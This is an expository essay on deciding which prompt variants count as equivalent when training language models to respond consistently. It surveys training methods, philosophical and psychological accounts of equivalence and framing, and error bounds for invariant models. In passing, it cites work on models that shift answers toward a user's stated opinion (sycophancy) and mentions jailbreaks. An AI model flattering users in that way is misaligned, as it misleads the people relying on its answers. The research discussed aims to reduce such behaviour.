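# Deciding which prompt variants should count as equivalent for invariance training

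## How invariance training works and where the set of variants enters

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text a person or another program supplies is the prompt, and the continuation is the response. People can write almost any request in more than one way by changing its wording, its layout, or the order of its parts, or by adding context. Each changed version is a prompt variant.

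Prompt sensitivity is a model's tendency to respond differently to variants of a prompt when the change should make no difference. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured it by adding typos, stray spaces, personas and paraphrases to standard test questions. Average performance fell by as much as 21%, and a single kind of change reordered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Large commercial models were also sensitive. Across six multiple-choice tests, typos and similar word-level noise lowered the performance of Claude Opus 4.5 by about 6% and that of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by about 9%. Newer models have since replaced both.

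Invariance training tries to remove this sensitivity from the model itself by rewarding it for responding alike to all the variants in a set. A prompt's equivalence set contains the variants that a training method treats as deserving the same response, and someone has to decide what goes into it. In their tests, Romanou and colleagues counted a change as harmless if the expected answer stayed the same and no information needed for it disappeared. That rule works for exam questions because they come with an answer key, which most requests lack.

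### One request in five versions

Take these five prompts:

- List three causes of the 2008 financial crisis.
- Name three causes of the 2008 financial crisis.
- What were the three causes of the 2008 financial crisis?
- Briefly, three causes of the 2008 financial crisis.
- List three causes of the 2008 financial crisis, as JSON.

Replacing "List" with "Name" in a prompt is about as safe as a rewording gets. Few readers would accept a response to one wording and reject it for the other, though "list" may suggest bullet points.

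The question form is less safe because the word "the" implies that there were exactly three causes, or that some textbook or lecture has settled on three. A good response might begin by saying that accounts of the crisis differ on the number, a remark that would be padding in a response to "List three causes".

An answer to the "Briefly" version should give the same causes but say less about each. A paragraph per cause suits the first prompt but is too long for this one, while three short lines would suit both. The JSON version changes the form of the answer (JSON is a text format that programs read). Bullet points would break the program that reads the output, and a person who had asked for a plain list would not want JSON's brackets.

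Whether "Briefly" and the JSON version belong in the set therefore depends on what the training compares. They could be included if it compares only which causes appear in the responses, but must be left out if it compares the responses token by token. Most of the methods below work on tokens or token probabilities.

### The training methods and their untested step

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general form that covers most of these methods. For two prompts $x_1, x_2$ and the model's responses $y_1, y_2$, they define a consistency score

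$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_1,x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\right] - 1 .$$

$R$ is true when two prompts stand in some chosen relation, and $S$ is true when their responses stand in a matching one. The score is −1 if $R$ is true and $S$ is false, and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes an ordinary objective plus a weight $\lambda$ times the expected score. For invariance, $S$ means "the responses are the same", and $R$ is the equivalence set, written as a relation between prompts.

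The formula does not include a method for finding $R$. The worked example concerns models that shift their answers toward a user's stated opinion, and there $R$ holds when two prompts are "semantically equivalent" but reveal different user preferences. Anyone applying the framework must therefore already have judged which prompts are equivalent, which was hard to do for the five prompts about 2008.

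The plainest method is to fine-tune a model, that is, to go on training it with chosen examples, on many phrasings that share one target response. Write $v_1,\dots,v_k$ for the variants in the set and $y$ for the target. Training pushes down the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_\theta(y \mid v_i),$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid v_i)$ is the probability of $y$ after prompt $v_i$ under a model with parameters $\theta$. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (2024) describes a typical version. A language model rephrases each instruction several times, and every rephrasing inherits the response that belonged to the original. The set enters with that inheritance. If $v_4$ happens to call for something else, the loss still makes $y$ more probable there.

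A different family of methods adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities differ between variants. The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $p$ and $q$ be the model's probabilities for the next token under two variants, and let $m = \frac{1}{2}(p+q)$ be their average. Then

$$\mathrm{JS}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{m(t)} .$$

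The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose a voice assistant gives "alarm" a probability of 0.9 and "calendar" 0.1 after one phrasing, and the reverse after another. The divergence is about 0.37. It would be zero if both phrasings gave 0.9 and 0.1, or if both gave 0.1 and 0.9, so the penalty does not indicate which answer is right.

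On its own, such a penalty can ruin a model. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a run with a closely related divergence and nothing else in the loss. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question whatever the image showed, and its accuracy fell to chance. Trainers therefore combine the penalty with a term for correctness. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, use

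$$\text{loss} = a\,\ell_{\text{original}} + b\,\ell_{\text{variant}} + c\,D_{\text{JS}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{original}}$ and $\ell_{\text{variant}}$ are the ordinary losses on the two prompts, both against labels carried over from the original, $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the divergence between the two outputs, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. The method goes by the name PPCL. In their tests on paraphrased commands to a voice assistant, adding only the divergence penalty recovered 9% of the accuracy that paraphrasing had cost in recognizing what the user wanted. Adding only the loss on the variants recovered 31%, and adding both recovered 57%.

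Qiang and colleagues kept a variant only if its BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, was above 0.85. Yet one pair they present as a success is "create an alarm for today at ten am" and "set a reminder for today at ten am". Before consistency training, the model classified the first as an alarm request and the second as a calendar request. Afterwards it classified both as alarm requests, which they count as a repair. But the assistant has separate categories for alarms and the calendar, and someone who asks for a reminder may well want a calendar entry. The model's earlier answer looks at least as good as the one it learned. The accuracy figures cannot reveal such cases because the test variants also take their intent labels from the originals.

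The same paper has a contrasting example. "Give mi moore lite" does not literally mean "give me more lite", and a model that reads it literally looks for a contact called Mi Moore. Qiang and colleagues include such sound-alikes on purpose, because speech recognition produces them and the speaker still wants more light. Here variants count as equivalent if the user intended the same thing, whatever the text literally means.

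Some methods need no answer key, because the model supplies the target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from a clean prompt, the request on its own, and a wrapped one, the same request with an opinion, story or other cue added. The model as it stands before training, with parameters $\theta_0$, answers the clean prompt, and that answer becomes the target for the wrapped one:

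$$\hat{y} \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}).$$

Using the model's own answer to the clean prompt as the target keeps the target up to date with the model's abilities. This method assumes that the answer is good and that the wrapping is irrelevant to it. Irpan and colleagues state the first assumption as a condition but build the second into how they make the pairs, and the loss cannot detect a wrapper that ought to change the answer.

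When no variant is the natural reference, the variants can jointly supply the training target. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) trains the model's predictions for randomly paired phrasings toward each other. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) instead take the answer that more than half of the variants produce, train the model toward it on every variant, and skip any example without such a majority. Across 11 datasets, this raised agreement between variants by 11.6% on average and F1, an accuracy measure, by 8.9%. They write that "We assume a set of V prompt templates that preserve semantic meaning". If that assumption fails, the majority answer is the one that suits whichever reading has more templates.

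### Conflicting gradients in the thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*

The most detailed comparison of these methods is *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026). It covers a small model (1 billion parameters or fewer) and an 8-billion-parameter model from each of two families, Llama and Qwen. Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others whose tasks did not occur in training. The variants came from human-written templates, which are fixed wordings with a slot for an example.

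Sadrieh first asked whether sensitivity comes from a few bad templates. For each example, take the gap between its best and its worst template, and average these gaps over a dataset; call this the local span. Then average each template's score over all examples and take the gap between the best and the worst template; call this the global span. The interaction fraction is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}} .$$

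If one template were always best and another always worst, $\rho$ would be 0. If template A succeeded only on example 1 and template B only on example 2, their averages would tie and $\rho$ would be 1. The mean $\rho$ over models and datasets was 54%, so more than half of the per-example variability came from the interaction between phrasing and example. Dropping the weak templates would not remove that variability.

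Sadrieh then computed a separate gradient for each template on the same examples. A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each model parameter to lower the loss. At least two templates' gradients had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 63% in the 8-billion-parameter one. A single template that differs from the rest is enough to count as a conflict, so with five templates and random signs, about 94% of parameters would conflict. The templates agreed far more than chance, and their gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated ones). Still, averaging the gradients in the smaller model canceled about a fifth of their magnitude.

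Sadrieh treats the conflict as interference and removes it with two methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE. Both drop part of each template's gradient, choose the sign with the greater total weight for each parameter, and average only the gradient values with that sign. The table gives the variance of a model's score across templates, averaged over the examples the model can solve under at least one template, so lower values mean steadier scores.

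| Training method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.149 | 0.036 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.114 | 0.031 | 0.124 | 0.033 |
| All templates of an example in one batch | 0.119 | 0.034 | 0.111 | 0.034 |
| Divergence penalty (PPCL) | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.143 | 0.036 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.063 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.033 |

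Merging the gradients roughly halved the variability of the two small models but gave no such advantage on the large ones, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters. The divergence penalty did best on the large Llama model and worst on the small Qwen. Plain shuffling gave the highest average score on three of the four models. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), a companion paper, instead finds the most reliable gains for the worst template when each batch holds a single template, so the best schedule is unsettled. In both studies, a large gap between the best and worst templates remained with every method, at least a third of average performance in the thesis and 40% or more in the paper.

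The gradients could also conflict because the prompts ask for different things. Sadrieh removed templates that changed the type of task, and the methods that compare outputs used only templates that share the same expected answer on every example. These restrictions help, but prompts with the same answer can still ask different questions. One dataset in the study includes a question about why someone's view of a movie screen was blocked. Some of its templates ask for the most plausible cause, while one asks for the more likely continuation of a sentence. Both have the same answer here, but the answers could differ in other cases because a likely sentence can name an unlikely cause.

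The 54% could be read the same way. "What were the three" and "List three" differ in meaning when the question is about the causes of the 2008 crisis, but hardly differ when it is about the branches of the US government, because there are three branches. A difference in meaning that matters for only some examples would show up as an interaction between phrasing and example.

Some of the evidence favors Sadrieh's view. The conflict is strongest in the model's earliest layers and fades with depth, which fits a disturbance caused by surface wording. But the thesis does not test whether differences in meaning cause the conflict instead. One could test this by asking people to rate how similar pairs of templates are in meaning, then checking whether the pairs rated as different conflict more. Until someone does, picking the majority sign risks discarding the part of the update that would have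 trained the model to distinguish templates that do differ in meaning.

Researchers face the same ambiguity when they measure a model's sensitivity to prompts without training it. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compares two prompts for ranking genes from the same table, one stressing statistical significance and the other effect size. The rankings differed, and the paper acknowledges that this may be partly because the prompts asked for different things.

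### Wrong inclusion and wrong exclusion

A wrong inclusion is a variant that is in the set but calls for a different response. In the notation of Pres and colleagues, $R$ is true where it should be false, and training penalizes the model for making a correct distinction. The reminder that became an alarm is probably a wrong inclusion. The JSON request would certainly be one if it were grouped with the plain request under a loss that compares tokens.

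A wrong exclusion leaves a variant out of the set even though it calls for the same response. $R$ is then false, so the score is 0 whatever the model does, and the model stays sensitive to that variant unless training on other variants carries over to it. Sadrieh's results suggest what a model loses when such variants are left out. As the two small models were trained on more templates per dataset, from one up to about six, their scores generally rose and varied less, with most of the gain coming from the first few additions.

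Guarding against wrong inclusions tends to cause wrong exclusions, and vice versa. For methods that compare outputs, Sadrieh requires templates to share the same expected answer, which reduced the usable templates for a dataset of Amazon reviews from nine to three. This rule excludes a template that expects "Yes", for instance, if most of the others expect "Positive", even when both words mean the same verdict on the same review. Whether that exclusion is wrong depends on what counts as the same response.

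## What it can mean for two prompts to be equivalent

Two prompts can be equivalent because their texts are similar, their literal content is the same, a reader would learn the same things from either, or the same responses would be good for both. Most everyday rewordings meet all four criteria, so the criteria are easy to confuse. But some pairs meet only some of them, so a set built using one criterion will contain pairs that another would exclude.

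### Closeness in an embedding

Under one definition, two prompts are equivalent if their embeddings are similar enough. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The prompts count as equivalent if the cosine exceeds some threshold.

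A program can apply this rule to millions of pairs, but it is the loosest of the four. "Move $500 from savings to checking" and "Move $500 from checking to savings" ask for opposite transfers, but most embeddings place them close together because they contain the same words and concern the same topic.

A threshold also fails to sort prompts into classes. A relation does that only if it is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if A is related to B, then B is related to A) and transitive (if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C). Similarity above a threshold is not transitive. Take four prompts:

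- A: Set an alarm for ten.
- B: Set an alarm to remind me at ten.
- C: Set a reminder for ten.
- D: Put a reminder in my calendar for ten.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that their vectors lie in a plane and that each is turned 25 degrees from the one before. Then

$$\cos(A,B)=\cos(B,C)=\cos(C,D)\approx 0.91,\qquad \cos(A,C)\approx 0.64,\qquad \cos(A,D)\approx 0.26 .$$

With a threshold of 0.85, which Qiang and colleagues used for a different similarity measure, B belongs with both A and C, but A does not belong with C. A higher threshold only increases the number of steps needed to reach a dissimilar vector. If every step just meets 0.85, three steps are enough to reach a vector at right angles to the first, and at 0.95 five are enough.

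Training makes the problem worse because "gives the same response" is transitive. Under Pres and colleagues' formula, a model avoids every penalty only if it gives the same response to A and B, to B and C, and to C and D. It must then also give the same response to A and D, even though that pair fell outside the threshold. A designer can prevent this by comparing variants only with one original and never using a variant as a new original, but the set then depends on which prompt came first.

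Another difficulty arises when the embedding comes from the language model itself. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, analyze models whose next-token probabilities have the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding of the text and $g(y)$ is a vector for the token $y$. They prove exactly when two such models give the same probabilities for every text, and the models' embeddings can still differ in shape. For a small example, let the second coordinate of every $g(y)$ be zero. A model that embeds two prompts at $(1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ gives the same probabilities as one that embeds them at $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. The cosine between the prompts is 1 in the first model and −0.8 in the second. Closeness in a model's own embedding can therefore change while the model's behavior stays the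 same. A separate model trained to measure similarity avoids this objection, though the bank transfers and the chain of alarms remain a problem for it.

### Truth-conditional equivalence

Two sentences are truth-conditionally equivalent if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. This is the same as mutual entailment, where each sentence follows from the other. Many prompts are commands or questions, which are neither true nor false, but two requests are equivalent in a similar sense if exactly the same responses literally fulfill both.

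The two bank transfers fail this test. "85% of patients survive at least five years" and "15% of patients die within five years" pass it, because every patient does one or the other. Pairs that an embedding would place far apart can also pass, since two sentences may have the same content but hardly any words in common.

Some philosophers have doubted that any two expressions have exactly the same meaning. Nelson Goodman's *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949) starts from the idea that two words mean the same if they apply to the same things. "Centaur" and "unicorn" both apply to nothing, yet they differ in meaning, so Goodman also compares the longer phrases that contain them. Some pictures are centaur pictures without being unicorn pictures. No two words pass this extended test, because for any words P and Q, the phrase "a P that is not a Q" is a description of a P but not of a Q. Goodman concludes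 that words can be more or less alike in meaning but never exactly the same. A designer who insisted on exact sameness would have no variants at all, so designers have to decide which differences matter.

W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) examines the proposal that two expressions are synonyms if swapping them in any sentence never changes whether it is true. In a language that only records facts, this test is too weak. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" would pass if every creature with one also had the other. Adding the word "necessarily" makes the test strong enough, because creatures with hearts don't necessarily have kidneys. But Quine argues that nobody can explain this "necessarily" without already relying on sameness of meaning. A method that requires variants to be "semantically equivalent" without explaining the phrase has the same problem.

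One approach from linguistics is to accept approximate equivalence and classify the changes that preserve it. In *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013), Rahul Bhagat and Eduard Hovy call two sentences quasi-paraphrases if they convey roughly the same meaning in different words, and they list 25 kinds of change that produce them. One replaces "buy" with "sell" and swaps the parties' positions in the sentence. Another replaces a number with one that is approximately equal, which is harmless in many news summaries but dangerous in a question about a dose. A designer can use such a list to accept or reject whole kinds of change for a given purpose, which is easier to defend than judging each pair separately.

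### Information equivalence

People rate a treatment more highly when they read that 85% of patients survive than when they read that 15% die. This is a standard example of a framing effect, in which equivalent descriptions lead people to different judgments.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman regarded such effects as failures of rationality. Their principle of description invariance requires equivalent descriptions of a problem to lead to the same choice. In a 1986 paper, quoted in Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, they called the principle "so basic that it is tacitly assumed" in theories of choice. They inferred that no single theory could both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should choose. Invariance training applies this principle to a language model.

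Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logical equivalence is the wrong condition for this principle. They explain their reasoning in a later chapter, *Framing effects and rationality*, starting with the best objection to it. The objection is that if A and B entail each other, whatever follows from A also follows from B. Someone who knows A can therefore infer exactly what someone who knows B can, so the two should choose alike.

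That reasoning assumes that an experimenter can give a person knowledge of A directly, but the person learns that a speaker *said* A. "The speaker said A" does not entail "the speaker said B", even when A entails B. Speakers can describe a quarter-full cup in many equivalent ways, and they do not choose among them at random, so their choice can be evidence of what they know or think.

Let $C$ be a background condition that matters to the listener's decision, such as the new treatment being better than the usual one. Suppose speakers choose between only two descriptions, "A" and "B", and use "A" more often when $C$ holds. By Bayes' rule,

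$$P(\text{“A”}\mid C) > P(\text{“A”}\mid \text{not } C)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(C\mid \text{“A”}) > P(C\mid \text{“B”}) .$$

A rational listener should then give $C$ a higher probability after hearing "A". Two descriptions are information equivalent if the listener can infer nothing relevant to their decision from which one the speaker chose. Sher and McKenzie keep description invariance as a norm, but only for information-equivalent descriptions.

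One of their experiments shows how large such a leak can be. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the participants whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Participants tended to name the color that had come up more often than they would expect from the die's sides.

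Suppose a listener cannot see the die and thinks both kinds equally likely, and that everyone who did not report black reported white. If the listener hears "black three out of six times", the probability that the die has one black side is $0.83/(0.83+0.36)$, or about 70%. If the listener instead hears "white three out of six times", which describes the same rolls, the probability is $0.17/(0.17+0.64)$, or about 21%.

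Listeners do draw such inferences. In a 2003 study by McKenzie and Nelson, a woman named Mary leaves her kitchen, returns to find that the contents of a glass have changed, and describes the glass. Participants had to choose whether it had been full or empty before. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, gives the percentages who chose "full":

| Contents now | Mary says how full it is | Mary says how empty it is |
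|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35% | 94% |
| Half | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. "Half full" left participants evenly divided, so the information in the middle row came from "half empty". People usually describe a container by how full it is, which makes "empty" the more informative word. One of the medical sentences may likewise be more informative than the other. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman, 2021) finds that speakers tend to name the larger part of a whole, and also tend to name the part that has grown. "85% survive" may therefore just be the default wording, while "15% die" suggests that the speaker had a reason to mention deaths.

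Sher and McKenzie's experiment with cups comes closest to a pair of prompts, because it used requests. Each participant had two clear cups, one full of water and one empty. The experimenter told them to pour water from one into the other and then put "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" in a certain place on the table. Both cups then held the same amount, so either cup literally fulfilled either request. Yet participants supplied the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty one, which fits how speakers use the words. Questionnaires showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

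These studies don't show whether the inference causes the framing effect or merely accompanies it. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which Leong and colleagues (2017) tested this. A first group read that a basketball player "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and rated the player as more valuable after "made". A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs, giving lower estimates after "made". Members of a third group each saw the player's full record, 40% made and 60% missed, together with one estimate from the second group. They rated the player more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read "made". The third group never saw a one-sided description, so the inference alone was enough to produce the effect.

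In the second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew how a typical player performs. The same people showed the usual effect for a medical treatment. Information equivalence therefore depends on what the responder already knows. Adding the survival rate of the standard treatment to both medical prompts should remove much of the difference between them.

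The order in which a sentence names two groups can leak information, even without numbers or a contrast between a positive and a negative word. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 US adults a report that girls do as well as boys at math, or the same report with "girls" and "boys" exchanged. They then asked which group is naturally more skilled. Among participants who did not cite these sentences as an influence on their judgment, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, and 35% did after reading the reverse. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%. The group named second seems to serve as the standard for the other. A program that treats "X is as good as Y" as symmetric would swap X and Y without warning.

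Fisher argues that the leaked information is not part of a sentence's fixed meaning, since a speaker can cancel it. One can say without contradiction that a player missed 40% of his shots and that this was a low proportion, but not that he missed 40% and made 70%. If Fisher is right, a test of mutual entailment would miss this information even if it made no errors. In practice, according to Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry, one can usually see by inspection whether two descriptions are logically equivalent, but finding out whether they are information equivalent takes research into how speakers choose their words.

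Automatic rewording makes the leak even harder to see. If a program picks the phrasing without regard to $C$, then "A" is equally likely whether or not $C$ holds, so by Bayes' rule the wording is no evidence about $C$. Ignoring the choice of words is therefore correct within such a training set. But the people who later use the model do choose their words, so ignoring their wording can be a mistake.

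### The dispute over description invariance

McKenzie and colleagues hold that description invariance depends on two assumptions, that descriptions convey nothing relevant to the choice and that rational preferences are complete. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Even the smallest improvement to either option ends exact indifference. A person with complete and consistent preferences therefore almost always has a single best option, and if they choose differently under two uninformative descriptions, at least one of those choices is wrong.

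People's preferences often leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose someone scores options on two qualities and considers one point on the first to be worth between two and three points on the second. Then they prefer an option scoring $(5,5)$ to one scoring $(4,6)$, but they have no ranking between $(5,5)$ and $(4,7.5)$, even if either is slightly improved. Choosing $(5,5)$ under one description of the options and $(4,7.5)$ under another is therefore consistent with their values.

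Open-ended requests often have no single best answer. For example, there are many good lists of three causes of the 2008 financial crisis. A model that gives one list when the prompt uses "List" and another when it uses "Name" has not made a mistake, though training it to give the same list would not make its answers less correct. A leak is more serious because giving both prompts the same response can be the mistake.

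In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) likewise treat framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. The hardest case for this view is a problem from Tversky and Kahneman (1981). A disease threatens 600 people. One program will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain program. When the same outcomes are described as 400 deaths for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 die, most choose the gamble.

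Anton Kühberger objected in 1995 that the certain option is only half described, and found that the effect disappeared when the description was complete ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"). But *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, a replication of a 2024 study by DeKay and Dou, finds that the effect persists with complete descriptions. Bart Geurts pointed out that putting "It's good that" in front of each description of the certain option produces two sentences that can hardly mean the same thing. The two descriptions therefore fail the swapping test that Quine discussed. McKenzie and colleagues reply that a difference in meaning has no clear bearing on the choice unless it also carries information.

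They concede that nobody has established such a leak for this problem. Both programs are described in the same terms, so the wording would somehow have to favor one of them. Sher and McKenzie offer suggestive evidence from asking people to describe the programs in their own way. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But both groups described the gamble with both its good and its bad outcome, so their descriptions do not match the wording of the original problem.

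The norm that Tversky and Kahneman defended therefore still holds when the choice of wording leaks no information and one option is best. However, Sher and McKenzie's argument shows that logical equivalence doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks. A designer who fills a set with paraphrases because they entail each other is assuming that it does.

### Task equivalence

Even information-equivalent prompts can call for different responses. "How many words does this question contain?" and "How many words are there in this question?" reveal the same things about the person asking and the situation, but the correct answers are seven and eight.

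Task equivalence avoids this by comparing the responses directly. Let $T$ be a use, which covers who is asking, what they will do with the response and what makes a response good. Let $p^*_T(y\mid x)$ be the probability that an ideal responder would give response $y$ to prompt $x$ in that use. Then

$$x \sim_T x' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad p^*_T(y\mid x)=p^*_T(y\mid x')\ \text{ for every } y .$$

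The definition uses a distribution because many requests have several good responses, and the better ones should be more probable. If preferences don't rank every pair of responses, more than one distribution may be ideal. Two prompts are then equivalent if they have the same acceptable responses and the same ranking among them, as far as there is one. Because equality is transitive, the relation sorts prompts into separate classes, which the similarity threshold could not do.

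Whether two texts are task-equivalent can depend on $T$. A clerk copying five-year survival rates into a table needs the number 85 from either medical sentence, so the sentences are equivalent for that use. They may not be equivalent for a patient deciding whether to accept the treatment, because if a doctor chose to speak of deaths, a good response might explain how the treatment compares with the alternatives. Task equivalence is stricter than information equivalence for the question about its own length but looser for the clerk, so no single ordering of the kinds of equivalence from loose to strict holds for every use.

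The use also determines which parts of a response matter. Let $h(y)$ be the part that the training compares. Two prompts then need only satisfy

$$p^*_T\big(h(y)\mid x\big)=p^*_T\big(h(y)\mid x'\big).$$

The choice of $h$ determines whether a review template that expects "Yes" is equivalent to one that expects "Positive". Excluding one of them is a mistake if $h$ maps both words to the same verdict, but correct if the loss compares tokens.

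Nobody can observe $p^*_T$, and for a prompt that leaves the task open it also depends on how one weighs the possible readings. Using the model's own distribution $p_\theta$ instead would make the definition circular, because two prompts would be equivalent whenever the model already responds to them alike. If a typo changed the answer, the two prompts would not count as equivalent, and training would have nothing to correct. For the medical model that learned to answer "Yes" to everything, all its questions would be equivalent. The method of Irpan and colleagues takes its target from the model's own answer, but it avoids this circularity because a person has already decided that the wrapping is irrelevant.

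A judgment from outside the model has to stand in for $p^*_T$. It can come from another model, which brings in that model's errors, or from the people concerned. For framing problems, Kahneman and Tversky eventually proposed that the person making the decision consider both versions and say whether the difference justifies different choices. They believed that most people, on reflection, want to be consistent, but they offered only anecdotes as evidence.

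Later results are mixed. In two experiments Deborah Frisch published in 1993, 69% and 47% of the participants who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem said both versions should get the same answer. McKenzie and colleagues described a doctor who could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% or that 20% remain sick, and added a pie chart to show that the two statements were equivalent. Just over half of the participants said the patient would do well to take the doctor's wording into account. Reading arguments for or against description invariance made no significant difference.

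In another experiment, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" than when it was described as "15% fat". When they saw the two descriptions side by side, 15% of all participants changed a rating, mostly to make the two match. After they had read arguments for both positions, only 2% changed one. Annotators deciding whether such a pair belongs in one equivalence set would probably disagree too, and clearer instructions might not resolve the disagreement. If the designer then takes a majority vote, two wordings that a large minority of users expect to mean different things will be counted as equivalent.

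## The error forced by a set that mixes different answers

Wrongly including a variant in the set lowers accuracy however capable the model is. The smallest possible drop depends only on how often users send each variant and the right answer to each.

### One answer for the whole set

A model that has perfectly learned invariance gives one answer to every prompt in a set, even when the prompts call for different answers. In an invented example, a voice assistant's set holds three phrasings: "set an alarm for ten" (70% of requests), "wake me at ten" (20%) and "set a reminder for ten" (10%). The first two call for an alarm and the last for a calendar entry. If the model always makes a calendar entry, it is wrong 90% of the time. The lowest error rate it can reach while treating the three alike is 10%, by always setting an alarm.

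Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove the general result. Let $p(v)$ be the share of all prompts that take the form $v$, and let $f(v)$ be the right answer to $v$. The total dissent of a set $S$ is

$$k(S)=\min_{y}\sum_{v\in S,\; f(v)\neq y}p(v).$$

The $y$ that gives the minimum is the most common correct answer, which can cover less than half of the set if there are more than two correct answers.

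The proof is short. A model's total error is the sum of its errors in each set. Within a set an invariant model $h$ gives a single answer, so its error there is the share of prompts for which that answer is wrong. This share cannot be smaller than the minimum over all possible answers, which is $k(S)$. Adding up the sets gives

$$\text{err}(h)\;\geq\;\sum_{S}k(S).$$

A model that gives each set its majority answer reaches this bound. Training on more data or making the model larger cannot lower the error further as long as the model stays invariant.

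An earlier version of the bound, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), assumes that all members of a set are equally common. For the three alarm phrasings, it would give an error of a third instead of 10%, so the frequency of each phrasing matters. These frequencies are also hard to get, and Wang and colleagues name the need for such knowledge as the main limitation of their theory.

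Wang and colleagues' best-known example uses images of digits. Turning an image upside down doesn't change the label of a 0 or an 8, but it turns a 6 into a 9. They tested a network whose design guarantees the same output when an image is reflected or rotated by quarter turns. If the ten digits are equally common, such a network must get at least half of the sixes and nines wrong, which limits its accuracy to 90%. On printed digits its accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. It exceeded the limit probably because in some fonts an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6, so the two don't always belong to the same set.

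Almost all of the loss in accuracy was on sixes and nines. The network recognized 63% of sixes and 76% of nines, compared with about 95% of each for the ordinary network. An average over many kinds of prompt can hide a variant that was wrongly included in the set in the same way. On handwritten digits, reflection also caused confusion between 2 and 5, and accuracy on twos fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, which a designer who checked only sixes and nines would have missed.

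A simulated robot had either to stack two objects, where mirroring the scene is harmless, or to sort objects by pushing one left and another right, where mirroring reverses the correct action. The highest success rate a mirror-invariant network can reach is 100% minus half the percentage of sorting tasks, and the network's measured rate stayed close to that limit at every mixture of the two tasks.

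### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic cases

Wang and colleagues sort each pair of an input and its changed version into one of three cases. In the correct case, both versions occur in use and have the same right answer, so treating them alike forces no error. In the incorrect case, both occur but have different right answers. These pairs are wrong inclusions, and only they add to the total dissent.

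In the extrinsic case, the changed version never occurs in the data. For example, a collection of upright digits contains no 4 lying on its side. For prompts, an example is a machine-made paraphrase that no user would type. It adds nothing to the error bound because its share of use is zero.

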